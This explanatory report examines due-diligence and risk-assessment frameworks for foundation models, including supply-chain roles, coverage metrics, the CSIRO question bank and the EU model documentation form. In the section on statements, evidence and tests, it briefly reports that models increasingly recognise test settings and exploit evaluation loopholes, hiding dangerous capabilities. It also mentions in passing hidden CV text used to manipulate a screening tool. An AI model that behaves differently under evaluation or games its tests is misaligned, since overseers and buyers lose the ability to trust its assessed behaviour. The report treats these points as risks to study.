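# Due-diligence and risk assessment frameworks for foundation models

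## What due diligence on a foundation model involves

Due diligence on a foundation model means gathering and checking information about the model and its developer before relying on them, and again when something changes. A bank does it before offering customers a chatbot, and a government department does it before buying a tool that summarises case files. In both cases, another company trained the model, usually without publishing much about what went into it, but the buyer will be held responsible for the results.

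A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can serve many uses. The name comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples included GPT-3, a language model that did a passable job on many tasks it had not been explicitly trained to do. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Article 3 defines such a model by its "significant generality", meaning that it performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and companies can integrate it into a variety of systems. The model is only a component, and under recital 97 it becomes an AI system once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

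### Model, use and context

Before foundation models, developers tended to build one AI model per problem. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, give as examples approving a loan, setting an air conditioner and spotting a cancerous cell in an image. A team curated data for that problem and trained a model on it, so whoever assessed the model also assessed its use. A bank checking a credit-scoring model knew who the applicants were, what decision depended on the score and roughly what a wrong score would cost.

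The risk from a general language model's errors depends on how the model is used. Piorkowski and colleagues contrast summarising a film review for personal use with summarising a legal contract. Suppose a model invents a detail in two of every hundred summaries, whichever kind of document it is given. An invented detail in the review might lead someone to watch a film they don't enjoy, while one in the contract might lead someone to rely on a termination clause that does not exist. The same 2 per cent error rate may therefore be tolerable for the first use but not the second. For other uses, such as brainstorming a short story, the user may not care that the model makes things up.

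Due diligence needs to distinguish a model's field of use, intended use and context. The *field of use* is the broad domain, such as hiring, and regulators often write their rules at this level. The *intended use* is the specific problem the model is meant to solve, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The *context* is who uses the model, who is affected, where it runs and where its output goes. An employer that sends its interview analyses outside the company takes on risks that it would avoid by keeping them internal, even though the model and intended use are the same. Piorkowski and colleagues, who work at IBM, call governing a model according to its use "usage governance". They also distinguish a use from a *task*, which is the technical approach. For example, summarising a meeting transcript is a use, and the task involved is document summarisation. The difference matters to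 a buyer because benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, mostly measure models without regard to any particular use.

Assessing the model separately from its use also saves work. A company that puts a model it has already examined to a second use can keep its findings about the model and examine only the new use and context. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, warned that even small changes to an application, including fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. Earlier findings may therefore hold only for the version the company examined.

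### Due diligence and risk assessment

Risk assessment means identifying possible harms, judging their likelihood and severity, and deciding what to do about them. It differs from due diligence, which establishes the facts about a model, though people often use the terms interchangeably. For example, a buyer who discovers that a developer never tested its model in Italian has done due diligence. The buyer then does risk assessment by deciding whether that matters for a help desk in Milan, how badly the model could mislead a caller, and whether to pay for a test. Even when due diligence has left no fact missing or false, the risk assessment can fail because someone misjudged the consequences.

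The voluntary *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026), sets out six steps: building responsible conduct into policies and management, identifying and assessing harms, preventing or reducing them, tracking the results, communicating what the company did, and helping to put right harm already done. Risk assessment belongs mainly to the second step. The steps run at the same time and repeat. The OECD's glossary describes due diligence as broader than ordinary risk management because it covers a company's business relationships as well as its own operations. For the buyer of a foundation model, much of the difficulty lies in the relationship with the developer.

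These documents define risk in different ways. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also counts good outcomes. The OECD focuses on harm that a company may cause to people, society and the environment, whereas a buyer's own risk staff may think first of fines and lost customers. These two views can differ widely. For example, a qualified applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly screens out suffers a serious loss, but the employer may never lose anything.

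### Who knows what about the model

A model usually passes through several organisations before it affects anyone. The *developer* trains the model. An *integrator* builds a product or system on it. A *reseller* sells access to the model or product, and the *deployer* uses the resulting system. One company may hold several of these roles.

| Role | Nearest term in the AI Act | What it can see for itself | What it has to ask others about |
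|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Training data and methods, its own test results, records from services it hosts | What integrators have added; whom the output affects |
| Integrator | Downstream provider | Its instructions to the model, filters, connected databases, its own fine-tuning data | Training data, the developer's test methods, coming changes to the model |
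| Reseller | Distributor, when it supplies a finished system | Its contracts and the documents it passes on | Nearly everything about how the model works |
| Deployer | Deployer | Its users, the people affected, real cases and what staff do with the output | The inside of both model and product |

According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a summary of the European Commission's guidance, an integrator that uses enough computing power to change a model becomes a model provider and takes on the developer's duties. Minor changes do not normally have this effect.

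No one in the supply chain sees the whole AI system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this with a hypothetical workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party service classifies the case as a crisis, a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match, and the company ends up with a formal report on a moment of stress. The language model responded appropriately to its inputs, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem, and each supplier could truthfully have vouched for its own component.

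Buyers get less information about a model the further they are from its developer. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum to US federal agencies from the White House budget office, tells purchasers to expect more information from sources closer to the original developer. What a reseller or integrator can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a study of language models in emergency settings, describes how packaging a model into third-party software further obscures its origins, and how easily engineers assume that a large company's product must work because the company sells it. With open-source models, there may be no vendor to question. Vought exempts models acquired under a free open-source licence from the memorandum's contract terms, but advises agencies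 to set up their own due diligence before using them.

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's compliance and software teams on a system that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist with the help of another company's model. The AI Act classes recruitment as high-risk and makes the integrator responsible for the finished system's compliance, even though proving compliance requires technical information that the model's developer holds and may keep secret. If the integrator cannot get that information, the employer using the system will struggle to oversee it, and the applicants are also affected.

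### Five kinds of document

Organisations have produced many documents to deal with this, under overlapping names. Most belong to one of five kinds, though some combine two or three.

A *risk taxonomy* is an organised list of the kinds of harm an AI model or system can cause. Some are "top ten" lists, others have dozens of entries, and at least one has more than a thousand. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, for example, groups risks by whether they arise in the training data, in the model's operation or in its output, and has a separate group for non-technical risks. Researchers and companies write taxonomies, and risk staff consult them, rather than fill them in, when deciding what to ask. Piorkowski and colleagues object that taxonomies give little or no guidance on which entries apply to a particular use.

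The developer fills in a *documentation form*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the AI Act requires a developer to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request, and to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The more familiar example is the model card or system card, a published summary of how the developer trained the model or system, what tests it ran, and which risks and limits it found. An acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model, often accompanies the card. Buyers and regulators read these documents and may set their headings, but only the developer can supply most of the answers.

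A *control catalogue* lists control objectives, which are the results that an organisation's safeguards should achieve. The staff in charge of each safeguard record how they meet the objective and attach evidence for an auditor, customer or regulator to check. A *questionnaire* collects information from people. Punzi and colleagues put the two side by side. One of their requirements, taken from the AI Act, is that the provider test the system before deployment against metrics fixed in advance. The matching questions cover which metrics and thresholds the provider chose, why they suit the purpose, what the alternatives were and at which stages it tested the system. An organisation can meet the requirement with a badly chosen metric. The questions make a bad choice harder to hide, but somebody competent has to read the answers.

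Questionnaires vary more than any other kind of document in who completes them. A buyer may send one to a vendor or give it to its own staff. In the design by Piorkowski and colleagues, the project owner describes the intended use, and a data scientist later answers questions about the chosen model using its public documents and test scores. "Not found in the documentation" is a valid answer. Reviewers then decide which of the risks identified from the answers are relevant.

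The last kind is the *developer's safety framework*, in which a company describes how it plans to manage risks as it builds more capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. The developer writes the framework and has to follow it, and governments, researchers and customers read it. A customer can learn from it what would lead the developer to hold a model back or add safeguards, but probably not much about a specific use such as summarising contracts.

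### Statement, evidence and test

All of these documents can contain claims of very different strength. "We screened the training data for toxic content" is a statement. Evidence for it would include the screening method, the amount of material removed and the results of later checks. A test would involve the buyer putting its own prompts to the model and counting the offensive replies. A form can look equally complete whether it contains statements, evidence or test results.

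The American memorandum shows how a purchaser might ask for more than statements. At a minimum, agencies must request the acceptable use policy, the model, system or data cards, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs. If the planned use calls for more, they may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as pairs of prompts that differ only in their political slant. Knowing the methods lets an agency judge whether a score is meaningful. But the agency still depends on tests that the vendor designed and ran, and Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute found the same weakness across the industry, where developers could choose which tests to run and could train a model on the questions later used to assess it.

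Certificates and reputations are weaker still as evidence about a particular system, because they don't show how the customer has set it up. ICAEW's *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025) reports on a panel held by the English chartered accountants' institute. In it, the auditor Franki Hackett describes a client who has signed up to ISO 27001, the information-security standard, buys from Microsoft and concludes that all is well. She replies that assurance depends on how the client has set up the model in its own environment.

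A buyer's own test has the advantage of using the buyer's own cases, but a small sample can miss rare failures. If 300 prompts drawn at random from real work produce no failure, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A deployer handling 10,000 cases a month could still meet close to a hundred failures each month. Buyers also have limited access. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists what developers and deployers hold and outsiders lack, including the model's internal workings, training data, design records, logs of real use and the computing power for large-scale testing. A buyer who can only send prompts and read replies may catch a model reproducing a copyrighted passage, but cannot establish what else was in the training data. Even well-funded testing before release has become less reliable.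 Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. This weakens both the developer's evidence and the buyer's test, and is a good reason to keep checking after deployment.

### Coverage and usability

Choosing among the frameworks is also difficult. Hackett told the accountants that so many voluntary ones had appeared that "it's hard not to find yourself cherry picking". A framework that looks easy may have blind spots. One written for military technology may be far too lax about the risks that matter to a client and far too strict about others. She is describing a problem of *coverage*, the share of relevant risks, stages in a system's life and affected parties that a framework addresses.

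An assessment can cover more by asking about more, but this is soon limited by its *usability*, meaning how far the people who must complete it can do so correctly and in reasonable time. Piorkowski and colleagues think it unlikely that any one member of an organisation knows the details of every AI risk, and the project owner who receives the form may have no technical training. A question that this person cannot answer, or answers with a guess, adds to nominal coverage without providing reliable information. Any framework therefore has to be judged on both what it misses and whether the people who have to use it can do so.

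## Measuring what a framework covers

A framework's coverage is the fraction of items on a reference list, such as a list of risks, for which the framework includes at least one question. If the list has *n* items and the framework includes questions about *k* of them, its coverage is *k*/*n*.

Suppose an employer considering a CV-screening tool sends the vendor a questionnaire with five questions. Does the tool reject women more often than equally qualified men? Could it reveal one applicant's details to another? Can an applicant manipulate it with text hidden in a CV? Does it invent qualifications? Can it explain a rejection? A manager checks the questionnaire against five headings: fairness, privacy, security, reliability and transparency. Each heading has a question, so coverage is 100 per cent (5/5). A colleague prefers a list of ten risks, which contains the same five and adds lower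 accuracy for people writing in a second language, personal data kept too long, recruiters who trust the score too readily, the lack of any way to appeal, and unannounced changes to the model. Against this list, the same questionnaire scores 50 per cent (5/10).

A coverage figure therefore means little without the list behind it, and a longer list isn't always better. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking output for toxic language would be excessive for a language model that picks out names and other items from a text, but important for one that writes text of its own. Removing irrelevant items makes the score more meaningful but also easier to inflate. The employer could strike off the five risks its form had missed and be back at 100 per cent, so anyone who shortens a list should write down why.

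The score also counts the questions asked, regardless of whether the vendor answers them or provides evidence. If the vendor answers four of the five questions and encloses test results for two, the employer has asked about 50 per cent of the ten listed risks but has answers on only 40 per cent and evidence on only 20 per cent.

Even a test result may show less than it seems to. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates this with published results for a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers placed email addresses in the text given to the model and then tried to make it reveal them. The model revealed no addresses when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure. It revealed them in 51 per cent of trials with one example and 84 per cent with three. A vendor that had run only the test without examples could truthfully have reported no leaks.

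The three researchers work at Eticas, an auditing firm, and in their entry for this risk they distinguish three kinds of leak. A model may reveal data that someone typed in earlier, reproduce data it memorised in training, or pass one customer's data to another. Eticas had tests for the first two and left the third blank, a gap that would not show up on a form with only one general question about leaks.

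### Risks, stages, people and principles

Risks are the things that could go wrong. Life-cycle stages are the points at which someone should ask about them, such as planning, design, implementation, testing, deployment or operation. Stakeholders are the people who supply the answers and the people the system affects. Ethical principles are the values a system should respect, such as fairness or *contestability*, which means that people can challenge a decision and have someone review it.

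A framework may do well on one of these lists and badly on the other, and even full marks on both can conceal large gaps. Eight principles and six stages make 48 combinations. A form with one question for each principle, spread over all six stages, would score 100 per cent on both lists but cover only 8 of the 48 combinations, or 17 per cent. It might include a fairness question only at the design stage, and so miss a bias that appears once recruiters use the tool on a new group of applicants. Not every combination deserves a question, but the two separate scores don't show which ones the form leaves out.

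### Sixteen frameworks in 2022

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined frameworks from several of these lists together in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*. They searched for frameworks in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their findings are now dated because most of the frameworks were written before organisations began buying general language models in large numbers.

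Xia and colleagues searched academic databases and Google, followed citations forwards and backwards, and scored the candidates for quality. They left out academic papers because they wanted frameworks in practical use, and excluded guidance too general to serve as an assessment. Sixteen frameworks remained, nine of them from government agencies. The sixteen included a draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and Microsoft's impact assessment template. Canada's assessment converts answers into an impact level, and Microsoft's template starts from a description of the system and its uses. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not represent the field, partly because companies keep some frameworks private.

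The reference list for principles was Australia's eight AI ethics principles. Eleven of the 16 frameworks stated which principles they followed. All 11 included wellbeing and human-centred values, 10 included fairness, eight included accountability, and only five included contestability. Those five were NIST's draft, the EU list, Microsoft's template, a World Economic Forum toolkit on children, and a tool for public authorities from the German organisation AlgorithmWatch. They were also the only ones that arranged their questions or checklists by principle.

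The earlier study credited 5 of 16 frameworks (31 per cent) with contestability, based on the principles that each framework declared. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping CSIRO team, later examined the questions themselves in five of the frameworks. It found a few questions on contestability in the Canadian assessment and in one from New South Wales, neither of which the earlier study had credited with that principle. It observed that other frameworks tend to deal with contestability implicitly, under transparency or fairness. The other three it examined, from NIST, the EU and Microsoft, had all received credit in the earlier study. A framework's declared principles therefore appear to be weak evidence of what its questions cover.

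Seven of the 16 frameworks did not specify any life-cycle stages. Of the nine that did, six applied to the whole life cycle and three concentrated on its early part. Only the framework from the UK's data protection regulator sorted its questions by stage, although a Dutch assessment of effects on fundamental rights did something similar with three broad phases.

The gaps concerning people matter more to a buyer. In all 16 frameworks, AI governance staff assessed the development team. Only three covered the role of procurers. Only the Dutch assessment specified who should answer at each step, and none specified the money, data or tools needed for each step. These designs rely on assessors being able to question the people who built the system, but an organisation that buys access to a foundation model may never meet them.

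Thirteen of the 16 frameworks used some form of questionnaire or checklist. Xia and colleagues' most general criticism was that the results depended on the subjective judgement of whoever filled in the form, and so on that person's beliefs and experience. They called for objective tools and techniques to support the answers. They also found that many frameworks listed questions without considering how one answer affects the next. Only the EU's online list changed its later questions in response to earlier answers. Only two frameworks asked about the risks that remain after an organisation has put safeguards in place or that the safeguards create, and both did so briefly.

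### NIST's framework and IBM's list

NIST published the finished version of its framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for it in a law of 2020, and according to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the drafting took 18 months and drew on extensive comments from government, industry and civil society. The framework applies to any sector. Its four functions are headings for kinds of work:

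- *Govern*: build a culture of risk management.
- *Map*: understand the context and identify the risks that come with it.
- *Measure*: assess, analyse and track those risks.
- *Manage*: set priorities among them and act.

The framework also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is hard to score for coverage because it consists of desired outcomes, which are closer to control objectives than to questions. For example, one outcome, reproduced in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), is that an organisation manages the risks and benefits that come from third parties. A buyer has to turn this into an answerable question, such as "Who will tell us when the developer changes the model, and how long beforehand?" Two buyers could start from the same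 outcome and write questionnaires with quite different coverage.

The Generative AI Profile, which NIST added in July 2024, is easier to compare with other lists. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as a companion document with twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or worsens, and more than 200 suggested actions linked to the four functions. These areas include data privacy, information security, harmful bias and *confabulation*, NIST's term for false content that a model presents with confidence. NIST is revising the main framework.

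IBM's AI Risk Atlas covers similar risks and groups them by where they originate. IBM has since added a category for agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf (*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). According to *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM uses the list to start conversations with companies considering deploying AI. The company decides which entries are relevant to its use and plans how to reduce those risks. It can also document the entries that don't apply, which provides the written reason a shortened list needs.

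Each entry in the atlas has a description, an explanation of why the risk matters, a public example where there is one, and links to related risks on other lists. The entry for hallucination links to NIST's "confabulation", which is nearly a synonym, and to "overreliance", from a list of security risks by OWASP, a software security organisation. Hallucination is a fault in the output, whereas overreliance is a mistake by the person reading it, so an employer that knows how often a tool invents qualifications may still not know whether its recruiters check them.

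Daly and colleagues, also at IBM, connected the atlas to NIST's profile using four kinds of link: exact, close, broad and related. They found that the two lists differ too much in focus, detail and structure to match one to one. For example, NIST has a single area for privacy, while the atlas has one entry for personal information in the data used to train or fine-tune a model and another for personal information revealed in the output. Only the developer can say much about the original training data, but a buyer can test for leaks in the output. A form with questions only about output would therefore cover NIST's privacy area but only one of the two atlas entries.

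The direction of a link therefore matters. Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their own entry on leaks of personal data to seven outside frameworks. They call it an exact match for the atlas's entry on output, a close match for NIST's data privacy area, and a narrow match for the AI Act's provision on attacks against confidentiality. They see this as a saving, because evidence about one risk can serve all seven frameworks "at the conceptual level". That is a fair claim for a leak test, which gives some evidence under each heading. But a vendor's statement that it has dealt with NIST's data privacy area doesn't show that it ran a leak test. A spreadsheet that records every link as a plain tick loses this distinction.

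### A common yardstick from MIT

One way to compare frameworks is to score them all against the same list of risks. The largest such list is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles it from existing classifications of AI risk, and the March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks extracted from 74 documents. A causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. A domain taxonomy sorts the risks into seven broad domains of harm, divided into 24 subdomains. The researchers built this taxonomy by revising an existing one for language-model risks until it could accommodate the risks they had found.

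The documents mentioned an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. They covered a much larger share of the shorter list.

| Document | Coverage of the 7 domains | Coverage of the 24 subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Average document | 67% | 33% |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | 100% | 42% (10) |
| IBM's AI Risk Atlas | 100% | 67% (16) |
| Document with the widest coverage | 100% | 83% (20) |
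| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | 14% | 4% (1) |

NIST's profile and IBM's atlas look equally complete when measured by the seven domains, but the atlas covers many more of the 24 subdomains. The right-hand column is not a ranking of quality. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* scores 4 per cent because it is a specialised report about what happens when AI systems interact, and a buyer planning to connect several agents might learn more from it than from any other document in the table.

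Some of the differences also come from how the coders classified risks. They did not count NIST's profile as covering the subdomain on security vulnerabilities in AI systems, even though information security is one of its twelve areas. That area includes both attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with their help, and the coders probably classified it only as the latter. Slattery and colleagues have not yet formally tested whether independent users would classify risks the same way, so a difference of one or two subdomains should not carry much weight.

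Across the whole collection, unfair discrimination appears in 63 per cent of the documents and compromised privacy in 56 per cent, but only 16 per cent mention unequal performance across groups, meaning that a system works less well for some people than for others. For an employer with multilingual applicants, that could be the main risk. Risks from AI systems interacting with each other appear in 7 per cent. Of the coded risks, 62 per cent arise after deployment and 13 per cent before it, while the rest span both periods or have no clear timing. A form drawn from typical taxonomies may therefore include few questions about how the developer built the model.

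These figures describe taxonomies and may not hold for questionnaires. The team excluded documents about how to carry out an assessment, as well as those limited to a single sector or category of risk. The repository also has no ratings of likelihood or severity, so a missing subdomain lowers a document's coverage by the same amount however serious the risk is.

Others have nevertheless used the 24 subdomains to measure coverage. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) used them to map the risks that OpenAI had chosen to prioritise. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, applied them to 684 US federal documents on AI, including laws, proposed laws and executive orders.

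The study improves on a simple count by measuring breadth and depth separately. Each document received a score for each subdomain: 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention without specific measures, and 3 for a clear description of measures and procedures, usually at least a paragraph long. Breadth is the share of all documents that scored 2 or 3, and depth is the share of those documents that scored 3. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems had the greatest breadth, with 332 documents (49 per cent) mentioning them. Only 73 of the 332 scored 3, a depth of 22 per cent. No subdomain reached a depth of 50 per cent.

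An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the scores after the researchers compared several models with human reviewers on six documents. The collection leaves out general banking, health and privacy law, so a risk that gets little coverage here may still be regulated. A buyer could apply the same method to any questionnaire by counting the risks it mentions, then counting those for which it requires a specific procedure or piece of evidence.

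Hung and colleagues also compared their counts with the views of 272 experts, which gives some idea of what an unweighted score leaves out. The experts' median rating for finance and insurance was "extremely vulnerable" in 17 of the 24 subdomains. Yet only 20 per cent of the federal documents that mentioned fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also mentioned that sector. A bank that based its questions on those documents could produce a long form and still neglect one of its most serious exposures.

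### The Responsible AI Question Bank

The CSIRO researchers responded to the gaps in their mapping study by trying to cover everything. Lee and colleagues chose five of the 16 frameworks, those of NIST, the EU, Canada, New South Wales and Microsoft, because they were internationally recognized, came from different regions and contained risk questions. They extracted 382 questions and merged those on similar topics, which left 293. Merging need not have reduced coverage, since an item counts as covered whether it appears in one question or five.

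After further revision, the bank had 245 questions in 26 categories, including 10 new questions drawn from the AI Act and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The team arranged the questions under the same eight Australian principles used as the benchmark in the mapping study.

| Principle | Questions | Share of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 57 | 23% |
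| Privacy and security | 47 | 19% |
| Reliability and safety | 42 | 17% |
| Fairness | 32 | 13% |
| Transparency and explainability | 32 | 13% |
| Human-centred values | 17 | 7% |
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | 14 | 6% |
| Contestability | 4 | 2% |

The question bank covers all eight principles, but its questions are spread unevenly among them. Accountability has 14 times as many questions as contestability, largely because it contains 40 questions on AI management, including all 22 from the ISO standard. The number of questions under a principle reflects how much earlier work discussed it, which may have little to do with the danger in a particular case. For a rejected job applicant, for example, a way to appeal could matter more than most of what the management questions cover.

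The question bank has three levels of detail so that no one has to answer every question. On transparency, executives answer a level 1 question about whether all users can understand the outcome. At level 2, managers say whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start. At level 3, practitioners say whether they looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job. Each question is also labeled with the life-cycle stage at which someone should ask it.

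This works best when all three groups belong to one organisation. An integrator using another company's language model can explain why it chose that model but probably not how the developer designed it. Grouping questions by principle adds to the difficulty because it puts questions for different companies under one heading. The fairness section, for instance, asks about bias in the training data, which the developer knows about, and about who the output will affect, which the deployer knows best. This grouping makes it easy to check a form against an ethics policy, but someone has to re-sort the questions by who can answer them before sending the form out.

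Lee and colleagues first tried the question bank in 2023 on eight AI projects at an Australian national research organisation, in fields such as food, health and energy. They selected three to five questions per principle, or 24 to 40 in all, and interviewed each project team for an hour and a half. A second round a few months later went into more detail. Accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because projects had not documented who was responsible for what. Teams also found matters they had overlooked. For example, the leader of a drug-discovery project had not considered who owned the chemical formulas stored in university repositories until an interviewer raised it.

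This is decent evidence that the questions prompt useful thought, but the trial had no comparison group, so it does not show that the bank finds more risks than a shorter form would. The conditions were also favourable, because the project leaders were researchers who could answer at all three levels. According to the paper, this may not be true in commercial projects, where people often know only their own part. The researchers rated contestability as a relatively low risk, but these were early-stage scientific projects, and the result may not carry over to systems that decide who gets a job or a loan.

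Participants complained that there sometimes seemed to be too many questions and that some didn't suit their project's stage, so the team added the stage labels. Each session covered 24 to 40 questions, or between two and a little over three minutes per question after allowing ten minutes for the introduction and wrap-up. At that pace, all 245 questions would take roughly 8 to 14 hours of interviews, not counting the time needed to find documents or run tests.

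The second trial ran from April 2023 to April 2024 and involved 28 companies that used or developed AI. It was meant to help investors judge how responsibly companies handle AI. The researchers tailored 5 to 10 interview questions to each company and worked with industry experts to choose 42 questions from the bank for a more thorough assessment. Investors who tested the material asked for clearer wording and for one overall question per principle, which the bank had lacked.

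This second trial was also meant to address a weakness that the authors admit in their design. Most of the questions are yes-or-no, which risks what they call a "checkbox mentality", where an organisation can tick every box based on poor documents and processes. They warn that answers need evidence, and that even a full set of detailed answers gives only a crude measure for the broader question above it. For the investors' version, they therefore attached a metric to each question. For example, a company that says it has a system for reporting serious AI incidents must also give the number of incidents it has reported to outsiders. A number is harder to fake than a yes, but it still needs interpretation, because a company that reports no incidents may have had none or may have failed to notice them.

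## What model developers document

Only the company that trained a model can answer many of the questions in these frameworks, and developers used to decide for themselves what to document. The EU now has a standard documentation form in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can sign to show how they meet the AI Act's documentation duties.

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to recording at least the information in the form by the time they put a model on the market. They may use the form or their own layout. They must update the record when the model changes and keep old versions of the record until ten years after the model's release. Signing the Code does not prove that a developer complies with the Act. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's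 model has to document only its own changes. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt if they meet the Act's conditions, unless the model poses *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

### Three readers

Each field in the *Model Documentation Form* has three tick boxes showing whether the answer is for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or integrators. The developer should give integrators the information marked for them without waiting to be asked. The AI Office must request its information, giving a legal basis and a purpose, and may ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The form has no box for deployers, so an employer that buys a finished CV-screening tool depends on whatever the integrator passes on.

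Some facts reach the three readers at different levels of precision.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Integrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or restricted uses | Full answer | Full answer | Full answer |
| Number of parameters | Figure to at least two significant digits | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of training, testing and validation data | Figure to at least two significant digits | Figure to at least one significant digit | Nothing |
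| Training time | Days elapsed and days of hardware use | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Computation used in training | Figure to at least two significant digits | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Full answer | Full answer | Nothing |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Full answer |

The form recommends a length for most of the written answers. These lengths total about 2,700 words for the AI Office and 1,100 for an integrator, of which 300 are about how to connect and run the model.

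### Identity, architecture and licence

The form opens with the developer's legal name, the model's name and versions, its release dates, and any earlier models it is based on. All three readers receive this information. Only the authorities receive evidence that the model is authentic, such as a digital fingerprint of its files or the web address of the service. An integrator that buys access through a reseller could also use this evidence, but would have to ask for it.

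The description of the architecture also goes to all three readers, but its recommended length is 20 words, enough to say little more than that the model is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Only the authorities get a longer account of the design and the reasons for it. All three readers learn whether the model handles text, images, audio or video, but only the AI Office and integrators learn the maximum size of an input. The number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, is a rough measure of a model's size. Only the AI Office gets the exact number, while the other two readers get a wide range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion.

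The authorities receive a list of the model's distribution channels in the EU and the level of access each one gives. For example, customers might be able to download the whole model through one channel but only send it prompts through another. Integrators receive a list of the channels open to them. The authorities also get a link to the licence, while integrators get only its type, though this hardly matters because integrators will see the terms before accepting them. The last distribution field lists any extra material the developer makes available, such as training data or code.

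### Intended or restricted uses

Everyone receives the acceptable use policy and the answer on intended uses, for which the form recommends 200 words. The developer may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits, and may write "N/A" if the model's licence makes it impossible to describe either. Another field, of up to 300 words, covers the kinds of AI system that integrators can build the model into, or the kinds they should not build it into.

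Whether a developer lists restricted uses or intended uses makes a large difference to someone planning a particular use. Suppose a bank wants to build a system that ranks job applicants. If the developer lists restricted uses and hiring is not among them, the bank knows the developer hasn't ruled hiring out, but not whether anyone designed or tested the model for it. If the developer lists intended uses, the bank may find "data analysis" and have to guess whether that includes ranking people. The form's examples include translation, scheduling and customer support, and several are closer to technical tasks than to the specific uses a buyer has to assess. Developers can also take the answer from their sales material, where they have a reason to describe the uses broadly.

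Three fields are only for integrators: the technical means of building the model into a system, the hardware it needs, and the software it needs.

### Training, data and energy

The form recommends that developers use 400 words to describe the main stages of training and what they designed the model to optimise, and another 200 to explain why they made their key choices, but integrators receive neither answer.

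Integrators get somewhat more information about data. Their copy of the form has tick boxes for the type of data (text, images, audio or video) and its source (web crawling, public datasets, private datasets, users, artificial generation or elsewhere). It also includes up to about 300 words on how the developer cleaned and processed the data. The authorities receive further answers on how the developer obtained and selected the data, what it did to detect unsuitable sources such as illegal content, and what it did about biases. They also receive a description of the data's scope, including the subjects, regions and languages it covers. The integrator's copy omits the mix of languages, which may be one of the most useful facts in the form for a help desk in Milan or an employer whose applicants write in a second language.

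The form specifically mentions that a national authority may need this information to check a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. If an authority looks into the bank's recruitment system, it could therefore read what the developer did about bias in the training data, even though the bank has never seen this information.

The last fields cover the computation and energy used in training, the computation needed to run the model on a benchmark task, and the methods used to measure them. The developer may write "N/A" for energy if a supplier has not provided the necessary figures. This information is only for the authorities, so a buyer cannot use the form to compare the environmental impact of two models.

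### No field for test results

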